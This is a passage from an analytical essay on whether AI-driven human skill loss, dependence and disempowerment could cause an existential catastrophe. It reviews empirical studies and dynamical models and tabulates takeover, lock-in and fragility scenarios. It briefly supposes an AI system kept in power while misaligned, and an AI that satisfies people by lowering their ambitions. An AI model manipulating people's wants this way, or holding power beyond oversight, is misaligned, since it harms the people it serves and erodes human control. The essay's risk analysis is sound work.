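*Work, Wellbeing, and Choice* (Chan, Bales and colleagues, 2026) reviews research on several groups of people who don't need to work or have stopped. In studies of American and Swedish lottery winners, 85% to 89% kept working. In one of the American studies, the average prize was worth $7.2 million, and even those who stayed at work had won $5.2 million on average. Many of the Swedish winners used the money to take a few weeks of unpaid leave or to cut their hours.

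This is encouraging, but lottery winners already had an occupation, with skills they learned when they had to earn a living, and employers still needed them. For a child who grows up knowing that AI will always do everything better, the greater danger is never-skilling. None of the groups in the review grew up in such a world.

The evidence on retired people is less reassuring. Over 90% of American retirees are satisfied with their lives, and many take up hobbies or volunteer. But retirement causes a decline in memory and other mental abilities. Researchers established this partly by comparing countries with different retirement rules, which makes it less likely that the decline appears only because people retire when their minds are failing. So people who are free to do as they like seem to do enough to stay satisfied, but on average not enough to keep their minds as sharp as work did.

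The review also found that older people benefit from as little as one hour of volunteering a week, which is less than 1% of their waking time. That may be enough to give someone a sense of purpose, but not to make them a good carpenter or violinist. A society could therefore solve Russell's problem of purpose and still lose most of its difficult skills.

People may also lose work that they would have liked to keep. In 1930, the economist John Maynard Keynes warned that once humanity had solved the problem of scarcity, it would be "deprived of its traditional purpose". One can no longer reply that machines mostly take over dull work. *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* (2026) compared job satisfaction with estimates from 2013 and 2023 of which jobs machines could do. In the 2013 estimates, the jobs most at risk tended to be less satisfying. This was no longer true in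 the 2023 estimates, which take language models into account, and AI threatened many jobs that people find meaningful.

A translator who loses her job can still translate poems for pleasure, and some will. But work gave her deadlines, colleagues and readers who depended on her, and most people find it hard to practice for years without any of these. I2 therefore seems likely for skills that are tedious to learn, such as statistics or plumbing, and unlikely for those that people enjoy from the start, such as dancing. How much people lose overall depends on which kind of skill contributes more to a good life.

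### Does abundance make up for the loss?

Even if people lose a great deal, they may gain more. In 2023, nearly 5 million children died before the age of five, mostly from preventable or treatable causes. Any of their parents would presumably have given up every skill they had, including reading and arithmetic, to save them. Robert Wiblin's introduction to Russell's interview with 80,000 Hours describes a future in which superintelligent AI gives everyone the living standard of an American richer than 90% of the country. That would mean a nearly tenfold increase in the world's annual output.

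Some achievements would disappear along with the suffering. Hurka thinks that Suits's utopia would lack an important good, because people there could play at medicine or farming but could never cure or feed anyone who needed their help. We admire Nelson Mandela more than the chess champion Garry Kasparov for this kind of reason. But nobody would keep malaria going so that doctors could have the satisfaction of curing it. Hurka compares the loss to that of compassion for real pain, which a perfect world couldn't contain either, and thinks that such a utopia might still be better on balance than any world where people have to work.

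Bostrom is also optimistic. He thinks that intense pleasure and beauty could make up for a loss of meaning, and that AI could set people challenges that engage them fully, which he calls "artificial purpose". He adds that loving and appreciating what is good might make a person's life meaningful even if they produce nothing. Hammerton objects that Bostrom never explains how to weigh these gains against the loss. Without a way to weigh them, we can't tell whether I3 is true.

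The answer depends on what we compare the outcome with. Suppose that we could score lives from 0 to 100, that the average today is 50, and that abundance would add 30 points. If losing their abilities lowers people's scores by 10 points, the average ends up at 70. People would be much better off than they are today, so I3 is false by that comparison.

But capable people who enjoyed the same abundance would score 80. If society could have had both abundance and human abilities, the abundance doesn't excuse the loss of abilities, just as curing a patient's cancer doesn't excuse a surgeon for carelessly breaking the patient's wrist. Enfeebled people would have lost an eighth of what they could have had, which is a real loss but probably not a drastic one.

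A perfectionist might say that people lose 60 points when they lose their abilities. That would leave them with 20, which is worse than today and a quarter of what was possible. So whether comfortable enfeeblement could be an existential catastrophe depends largely on how much of a good life consists of using one's abilities. Someone who thinks this is a small part should regard such enfeeblement as a serious but limited harm, and a hedonist should not regard it as a harm at all.

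Reasonable people will therefore disagree most about premise I3. Sixty points seems too high to me, because it implies that a comfortable person with good friends and few skills has a much worse life than the average person today, who may be skilled but also poor or ill.

### Can contented people be worse off?

The cheerful woman doesn't think she has lost anything, and others may have no right to disagree with her. Some evidence suggests that people like her would be content. Chan and colleagues report that unemployed people feel about as good from day to day as people with jobs, although they are much less satisfied with their lives as a whole. When unemployed people reach retirement age, their well-being can rise even if their income and routine stay the same. Part of what hurts them seems to be that others expect them to work, and that expectation would disappear if nobody worked.

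Contentment is unreliable evidence that someone's life is going well, because people's situation shapes what they want. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of an orphan who has trained as a monk since early childhood. He is free to leave and become a cook or a gardener, but he has no idea what those lives are like, so he chooses to stay. He gets what he wants, but he might have been better off as a gardener. The cheerful woman is in the same position if she has never learned to do anything difficult.

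AI could make this worse by changing what people want. Wiblin describes how video recommendation systems, which companies built to keep people watching, can push users toward more extreme views because such users are easier to predict. An AI tasked with keeping people satisfied might likewise do this more easily by lowering their ambitions than by helping to achieve them. High satisfaction would then be poor evidence that people's lives were going well.

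Krook answers with the case of the "happy slave". Slave owners in the American South defended slavery by claiming that the people they held were happy. Krook quotes Frederick Douglass, who had escaped from slavery and wrote that slaves sing most when they are most unhappy. Douglass's observation refutes the slave owners by showing that enslaved people were not content, which leaves open what to say about someone who really is. Krook adds that people without freedom can't be truly happy, but a person who disagreed would want to know why.

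If we discount the cheerful woman's contentment because she has never known anything else, we have the same reason to discount our belief that she is missing something, since our own wishes also come from our situation. In a US poll that Chan and colleagues cite, 67% of respondents said that people need jobs to have purpose and dignity, as we would expect from people who grew up having to work.

The fairest judges would be people who had lived both with AI doing most things for them and by their own skills, which is how Mill proposed to compare pleasures. For example, every eighteen-year-old could spend two years learning to sail, cook and repair machines, with good teachers and no AI. If nearly all of them then returned to the easier life and never missed those two years, it would be hard to argue that they were wrong. If many wanted to stay, we would have reason to think that people living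 the easier life were missing something.

Contentment also affects I4. If enfeebled people were miserable, I3 would be easy to accept, but they would have a strong reason to relearn what they had lost, and a generous AI would teach them. If they were happy, they would have no such reason, so the loss might well last, but showing that it was so bad would be harder. The intrinsic-loss argument works best for people who feel content but are much worse off than they could have been, which is possible only if well-being doesn't depend on people's own feelings and wishes.

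Even then, the loss might not be permanent, because each new generation could still decide to learn. I4 would be true only if people kept choosing the easy life for as long as humanity survives, or if something took the choice away.

### If only some people lose their abilities

The loss would probably be uneven. Suppose one person in ten keeps a full range of abilities and the other nine lose most of theirs. The lock-in argument would then give little reason for concern, because 800 million capable people are more than enough to notice and correct mistakes. But the intrinsic loss would still be nine-tenths as large as if everyone had lost their abilities, since one person's skill at the violin doesn't give her neighbor the experience of playing it.

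But the capable tenth would make the loss much less likely to last, because they could teach anyone who wanted to learn, and their example would show other people what they were missing. The cheerful woman would no longer be like the monk who has never seen a garden, so if she still preferred her own life, her preference would count for more.

It would also matter who the capable people were. If they were the people who liked learning, most of the others would have little to complain about. If they were the elite that Danaher and Nyholm expect, who keep the creative work because they own or supervise the machines, the others would have lost their abilities without much choice. That would be a grave injustice, perhaps to billions of people, but not an existential catastrophe as long as their children could still learn.

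Everyone might also keep a few abilities and lose the rest. This kind of specialization is already normal. Most accountants can't grow wheat. A woman who built excellent boats and left everything else to AI would have a life full of achievement by either Hurka's standard or Bradford's, so I2 would be false for people like her.

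## Which combinations are enough for each kind of catastrophe?

Each of the four arguments requires a different mix of skill loss, dependence and disempowerment, and some require only one of them. The intrinsic-loss argument is about people like the cheerful woman, who has never cooked a meal. Whether she can cook hardly matters for the fragility argument, because she would be in danger only if nobody could get food to her when the AI stopped.

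The table covers all eight combinations. Each cell lists what else would have to be true for that combination to lead to the catastrophe, and "No" means the combination isn't enough. An existential catastrophe would also have to be permanent. The lock-in column includes anything that makes a fault last, such as a loss of power, although the lock-in argument itself is about lost competence.

| Combination | Fragility | Lock-in | Takeover | Intrinsic loss |
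|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | No | No | The attacker could beat people at full strength | No |
| Skill loss | No | Nobody notices the fault, or a single mistake is fatal | Skilled people would have stopped the attacker | Abilities are a large part of a good life |
| Dependence | AI fails widely and for long, and fallback capacity is low | No, only a delay while people build a replacement | The attacker controls AI that people can't do without | No |
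| Disempowerment | No | Whoever has power won't fix the fault | The attacker no longer needs people who could refuse to help | People lose control of their own lives |
| Skill loss and dependence | AI fails widely and for long | There is a fault, and no AI adviser that people can rightly trust | Skilled people could have stopped the attacker or managed without the AI | Same as skill loss |
| Skill loss and disempowerment | No | Whoever has power won't or can't fix the fault | Skilled people with a say could have stopped the attacker | Abilities and control together are a large part of a good life |
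| Dependence and disempowerment | AI fails widely and for long, and whoever has power kept too little fallback capacity | Whoever has power won't fix the fault | The attacker controls vital AI or no longer needs people's help | Same as disempowerment |
| All three | AI fails widely and for long | There is a fault, and neither AI nor whoever has power corrects it | Nothing else, such as defensive AI, stops the attacker | Abilities and control together are a large part of a good life |

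Dependence alone can be enough for fragility, disempowerment alone for lock-in, and skill loss alone for intrinsic loss. A society that prevented only one of these conditions would still be exposed to the catastrophes the other two can cause. Hendrycks and Mazeika put all three conditions into one sentence, so a reader could easily and mistakenly conclude that there is little to worry about until all three have come true.

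Dependence appears in every row where the fragility argument works. Fallback capacity also has to be low, whether because people forgot how to do the work or because a company dismissed its staff. Disempowerment makes low fallback capacity more likely. Voters who feared hunger could make their government store extra food, but a government that no longer needed their votes or their work might store food only for itself.

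Skill loss alone usually isn't enough for lock-in, because people can switch off a system they don't need. If AI sets a museum's opening hours badly and nobody remembers how to plan a schedule, the museum can open at nine every day. The disability benefits office has no such simple fallback, because three million people need its payments.

Disempowerment alone can make a fault last if whoever has power doesn't want to fix it. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, a response to Kulveit and colleagues, doubts that humans would all lose power together without misaligned AI, and expects power to end up with a few people instead. If that is right, either a few people or a misaligned AI would be in charge in this case. A few people in charge would probably fix the faults that hurt them, so the faults that last would be those that hurt only other people.

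### People who keep power without competence

Suppose a government has a laboratory that stores deadly viruses. Its founders made engineers test the air filters every month. Forty years later, nobody at the ministry knows what the tests are for. The filters have always passed, so the minister cancels the tests to save money. The country doesn't need the laboratory, and the minister has full authority over it. People have lost only the knowledge of how to run it safely.

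Critch and Krueger worry about this kind of case, in which people mismanage hazardous technologies inherited from earlier generations. In most versions of the lock-in argument, people have years to relearn what they have forgotten, but here the first serious mistake could kill millions. Suppose, for illustration, that the chance of a fatal accident each year is 0.01% with skilled staff and 0.1% with unskilled staff. Over a century, the chance of at least one such accident would be about 1% with skilled staff and 9.5% with unskilled staff.

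The minister could avoid the mistake by asking an AI system what the tests are for, so the case also requires that the minister doesn't think to ask or has no good reason to trust the answer. The earlier generation could also have destroyed the viruses while it still knew how.

In this case, people would be safer with less power. If an AI system could veto the minister's decision, the tests would probably continue. But a government that gave AI a veto over everything it no longer understood would eventually have little left to decide, so skill loss would have led to disempowerment.

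Critch and Krueger also note that an AI system can become deadly without changing, if people lose the ability to control it or to survive its effects. Their example is a conflict that destroys resources, but enfeeblement could have the same result.

### How skill loss and dependence reinforce each other

Grey and Segerie describe a loop in which people who lose a skill rely more on AI, get less practice, and lose more of the skill. They add that people may also lose the ability to tell when the AI's advice is unsuitable, and so miss the cases where they would otherwise have stopped and done the work themselves.

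Huang and Vishnoi (2026), in *Path Dependence under Adaptive AI Delegation*, turn this loop into a mathematical model. In simpler notation than theirs, s is a person's skill, d is the share of her tasks that she gives to AI, and a is the AI's skill, all between 0 and 1:

rate of change of s = s(1 − s) × [(1 − d)(1 − s) − f·d·s]

rate of change of d = k·d(1 − d) × [(1 − s)² − (1 − a)²]

In the first equation, her skill improves with the tasks she does herself and fades with the tasks she delegates, at a speed that depends on f. In the second, she delegates more when her errors are bigger than the AI's, and k sets how quickly she changes her habits.

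If she always delegated the same share, her skill would settle at one level. Because she adjusts the share, there are two stable outcomes. She ends up either with full skill and no delegation, or with no skill and complete delegation, depending on which side of a tipping line she starts. For someone exactly as skilled as the AI, the line is at:

d = (1 − a) ÷ (1 − a + f·a)

With f = 2 and an AI skill of 0.5, she loses her skill if she starts by delegating more than a third of her tasks. If she and the AI both have a skill of 0.9, delegating just over 5% is enough. Better AI therefore makes the low-skill outcome more likely. Beginners are also more at risk than experts, so whether they practice before delegating matters a great deal.

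In this model, someone who starts out less skilled than the AI may do better work with it at first, but she eventually does worse than if she had never used it. This happens only if practice would eventually have made her better than the AI. If no human could match the AI, delegating would never make the work worse, and she would lose only the ability to do it alone. The model's outcomes are also probably too extreme. When Huang and Vishnoi let people learn from the AI's work, people could still end up with low skill, but they kept some of it. Huang and Vishnoi built the model to explore what could happen and did not fit it to data from real people.

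There is weak evidence of the loop. *AI, Metacognition, and the Verification Bottleneck* (2026) surveyed people three times as they took up AI. Their confidence in solving difficult problems alone fell from 90.0% to 72.7%, while the share who saw AI as a normal tool for regular work rose from 19.0% to 65.2%. They may have lost skill, or become more modest after noticing how much better the AI was.

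The loop can also run in reverse. According to *Predictive Assistance and the Temporal Dynamics of Exploratory Compression* (2026), AI can raise human ability if it offers competing explanations and leaves people to judge them. The same answer may help an expert explore further but replace a beginner's thinking. A school that noticed falling skill could add more protected practice, which would weaken the loop just when it became dangerous.

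*Cognitive Commons in the Age of Generative Intelligence* (2026) extends the loop from one person to a society. People who work hard on a problem often add to shared knowledge, for example by publishing the answer. More accurate AI gives them less reason to try, so shared knowledge shrinks, and the AI that depends on it gets worse. A society could therefore damage its AI by losing its own skills. But this matters less as AI produces more knowledge itself, as the program AlphaFold did by predicting protein structures.

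### Does dependence come before disempowerment?

In *gradual disempowerment at the scale of one user*, a LessWrong post, the author asks a phone where to eat, lets AI rewrite an email and uses it to choose between two suppliers. The advice is good each time, so it makes sense to ask again. After a week, the author has trouble telling real decisions from suggestions that only needed a tap on "yes". A traveler with a wrong paper map ends up in the wrong town and learns from the mistake, but a good assistant rarely fails so obviously.

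The author is about 80% confident that successful delegation leads to more delegation, but only about 40% confident that this results in lasting disempowerment. Even 40% seems high for the cases in the post. Someone who always follows an AI's restaurant recommendations can still ignore one, and would suffer no serious harm if their phone broke. Grey and Segerie's example of organizations is more worrying. When AI decides on loans or medical treatment, people lose the loan officer or doctor who might have taken their side, even if they never use AI themselves.

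Disempowerment can also come first. If a government replaces its clerks with AI, the clerks lose their influence the same day. The country becomes dependent on the AI only years later, when the former clerks have retired and nobody else could do the work. By then it may be hard for anyone to insist on keeping a fallback.

### A model of human and AI cognition

Jolakoski, Trajanov and colleagues (2026), in *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution*, ask when AI would raise or lower human abilities. They use two abilities from intelligence research, both on a scale like that of an IQ test. X is fluid intelligence, the ability to reason about new problems, and Y is crystallized intelligence, the knowledge and skills a person has acquired. With their numbers rounded, the equations are:

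rate of change of X = 8.37 + (−0.244 + a₁h)X + (0.125 + a₂h)Y

rate of change of Y = 2.13 + (−0.155 + a₃h)Y + (0.161 + a₄h)X

Without AI, h is zero. Each ability then tends to fade but also supports the other, and they settle at about 88 for reasoning and 105 for knowledge. The numbers a₁ to a₄ are the effects of AI at full strength, which can be good or bad. How much of that strength people feel depends on R, the AI's capability divided by a combined measure of human ability:

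h = R⁴ ÷ (R⁴ + 1)

Jolakoski and colleagues estimate R at 0.54 from a frontier model's test scores, which makes h about 0.08. They assume that AI quickly reaches a ceiling, K₀ + 0.22X + 0.31Y, where K₀ is the part that doesn't depend on human abilities. If people get worse at reasoning, the ceiling falls by proportionally less than human ability does, so R rises and the effects of AI get stronger.

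Suppose that AI makes reasoning fade faster but also helps people turn reasoning into knowledge, and that we measure each effect as a share of the coefficient it changes. Both abilities fall if the help is smaller than the harm, and both rise if it is more than 1.89 times as large. In between, people know more but reason less well. With a harm of 0.5, the changes are:

| Help | Change in reasoning | Change in knowledge |
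|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | −5.8 | −4.1 |
| 0.70 | −2.1 | +3.4 |
| 1.20 | +2.3 | +12.2 |

The model can also have a tipping point, beyond which human abilities no longer settle at any positive level. The tipping point appears if AI weakens the support that reasoning gives to knowledge by at least 1.234 times its normal size. At 1.5 times, the tipping point is at K₀ = 11.98. At normal human ability, this would put the ceiling for AI at about 64 on a scale where 100 is a well-educated adult. If AI instead weakens the support that knowledge gives to reasoning, a tipping point appears only when the weakening reaches 2.605 times that support's normal size.

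A weakening of more than 1 means that AI at full strength would cause good reasoning to reduce what people know, which is a strange assumption. Jolakoski and colleagues suggest that people who offload their thinking may reason less while they learn. This explains why reasoning might stop adding to what people know, but not why it would reduce it.

With other extreme values, human abilities rise and fall in a 31.5-year cycle. Average reasoning swings between about 9 and 43 points, on a scale where today's average is 100, so the cycle is better evidence of how the equations behave than of what would happen to people.

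Jolakoski and colleagues varied the effects of AI in their model instead of measuring them, and they say irreversible decline is still a hypothesis. The model describes one average person and assumes that human and machine ability fit on the same scale. It has no variable for how much people need AI or how much say they have, so it can represent skill loss but not dependence or disempowerment.

### Small losses and a final trigger

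*Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (Kasirzadeh, 2024) distinguishes two ways AI could cause an existential catastrophe. A decisive catastrophe is sudden, as when a superintelligent system wipes people out. In an accumulative catastrophe, many smaller harms, such as disinformation, cyberattacks and lost jobs, wear down society's resilience until a further shock causes an irreversible collapse.

Enfeeblement fits the accumulative type well, because each step can be harmless. Suppose the country in the food example starts with a fallback capacity of 60%, just enough to hold out indefinitely, and loses two percentage points every year. After 11 years its capacity is 38%, and stocks would last almost 32 days. After 12 years it is 36%, and they would last 29 days. The country could therefore survive a 30-day failure after 11 years but not after 12, although it lost no more capacity in the twelfth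 year than in any other.

This explains how a modest shock could cause a collapse, but not why civilization would never rebuild (premise F5). A series of small losses doesn't make that premise easier to defend, but it does make it harder to decide when to act, because there is no obvious year in which to stop.

### More reliable AI

More reliable AI is less likely to fail in many places at once (F2) or for longer than stocks last (F3). But it also gives people less practice, as Bainbridge pointed out about automation, so they are more likely to lose the competence to correct a fault (L3). *Cognitive Amplification vs Cognitive Delegation in Human-AI Systems* (2026) calls this a loss of resilience, in which people still do well on ordinary days but cope worse when something changes.

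The lost practice can even make the fragility argument stronger. Suppose one AI system fails for two days every year. People keep in practice, fallback capacity stays at 50%, and a 7-day food reserve would last 70 days. Another system fails only once in 50 years, for 30 days. By then nobody remembers how to do the work, fallback capacity is 10%, and the same reserve lasts 14 days. The second system causes a famine, even though it is down for only 30 days in 50 years while the first is down for 100. The second system would be better if engineers could keep its one failure under two weeks.

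In *The enrichment paradox*, Park, Kim and Han (2026) simulated this effect with a model in which learning requires both practice and some existing skill. When the AI was nearly as good as human experts and never failed, skill settled at 0.127 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.346 when the AI was unavailable a quarter of the time.

In the simulation, skill drops sharply once AI reaches about 85% of expert performance, a threshold Park and colleagues call a hypothesis. By their measure, an average of four tests, GPT-4 passed that level in March 2023, but passing a bar exam doesn't show that an AI can do a lawyer's job. Their estimates of how fast skills fade also use the Polish colonoscopy study, and the drop it found may have had other causes.

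Park and colleagues also claim that a society that relied on AI for a decade would need centuries of practice to recover. This doesn't follow from their equation, in which people with no skill learn very slowly at first but speed up as skill returns. If α is the speed of learning, a society that stopped using AI would go from zero to half of full skill in about 4.6/α. Their timescale is 100/α, more than 20 times longer.

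Nobody should make hospital software unreliable on purpose to keep doctors in practice, because planned drills can provide the same practice when patients are safe.

### An off switch and compulsory practice

Keeping AI easy to switch off weakens the takeover argument, because people can stop a system that misbehaves. It also makes a faulty system easier to replace. But if one official can switch off a country's food deliveries, so can a hacker who steals her password, which makes F2 more likely. An official who can switch off defensive AI could also help a coup.

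Giving each hospital and food company its own switch would avoid much of this danger, since nobody could turn everything off at once. But it would also take longer to stop a dangerous system that was running everywhere. Either kind of switch helps only if people can manage without the AI once it is off.

Compulsory practice without AI weakens more premises than any other measure here. It makes people better able to take over after a failure, correct a fault and catch an attacker, and it preserves some of the abilities that are valuable in themselves according to the intrinsic-loss argument. In Park and colleagues' simulation, requiring people to do 20% of their tasks without AI raised their skill from 0.159 to 0.305. Park and colleagues describe this kind of measure as preserving most human ability, but 0.305 is less than a third of full skill. Skill rose above half only when people did 40%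 of their tasks without AI.

Practicing without AI has drawbacks too. Suppose AI misses 2% of tumors and doctors working alone miss 5%. If doctors work alone one day in five, a hospital group that sees 10,000 tumors a year will miss 260 instead of 200. Doctors could practice on old scans instead, where mistakes hurt nobody, but the group would still have to pay for their time.

Practice also does little about disempowerment. A country could train excellent engineers through weekly practice and still give them no say in how it uses AI.

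### Adding up risks that share a premise

Several routes to catastrophe may depend on the same skill loss, and this affects both the total risk and the value of preventing it. Suppose, again for illustration, that widespread skill loss has a 50% chance of happening. If it happens, it opens three independent routes to catastrophe, each with a 10% chance. The chance of avoiding all three is then 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9, or 72.9%, so the total risk is:

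0.5 × (1 − 0.9³) ≈ 13.6%

Preventing skill loss would remove all of this risk. Halving the chance of skill loss would lower the total to 6.8%, while completely closing one of the three routes would lower it only to 9.5%. If new evidence made researchers certain that skill loss was coming, the total would double to about 27%.

The routes might not be independent. The total would be 5% if they always occurred together, for example because one war would set off all three, and 15% if no two of them could both happen.

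The calculation also assumes that every route needs skill loss, but the table shows that fragility does not. Suppose the fragility route has a 10% chance with skill loss and a 6% chance without it, because companies may dismiss their staff and scrap their equipment anyway. The total is about 16.6%, and preventing skill loss lowers it to 6%. To remove the remaining 6%, a society would also have to keep enough staff and equipment to work without AI.
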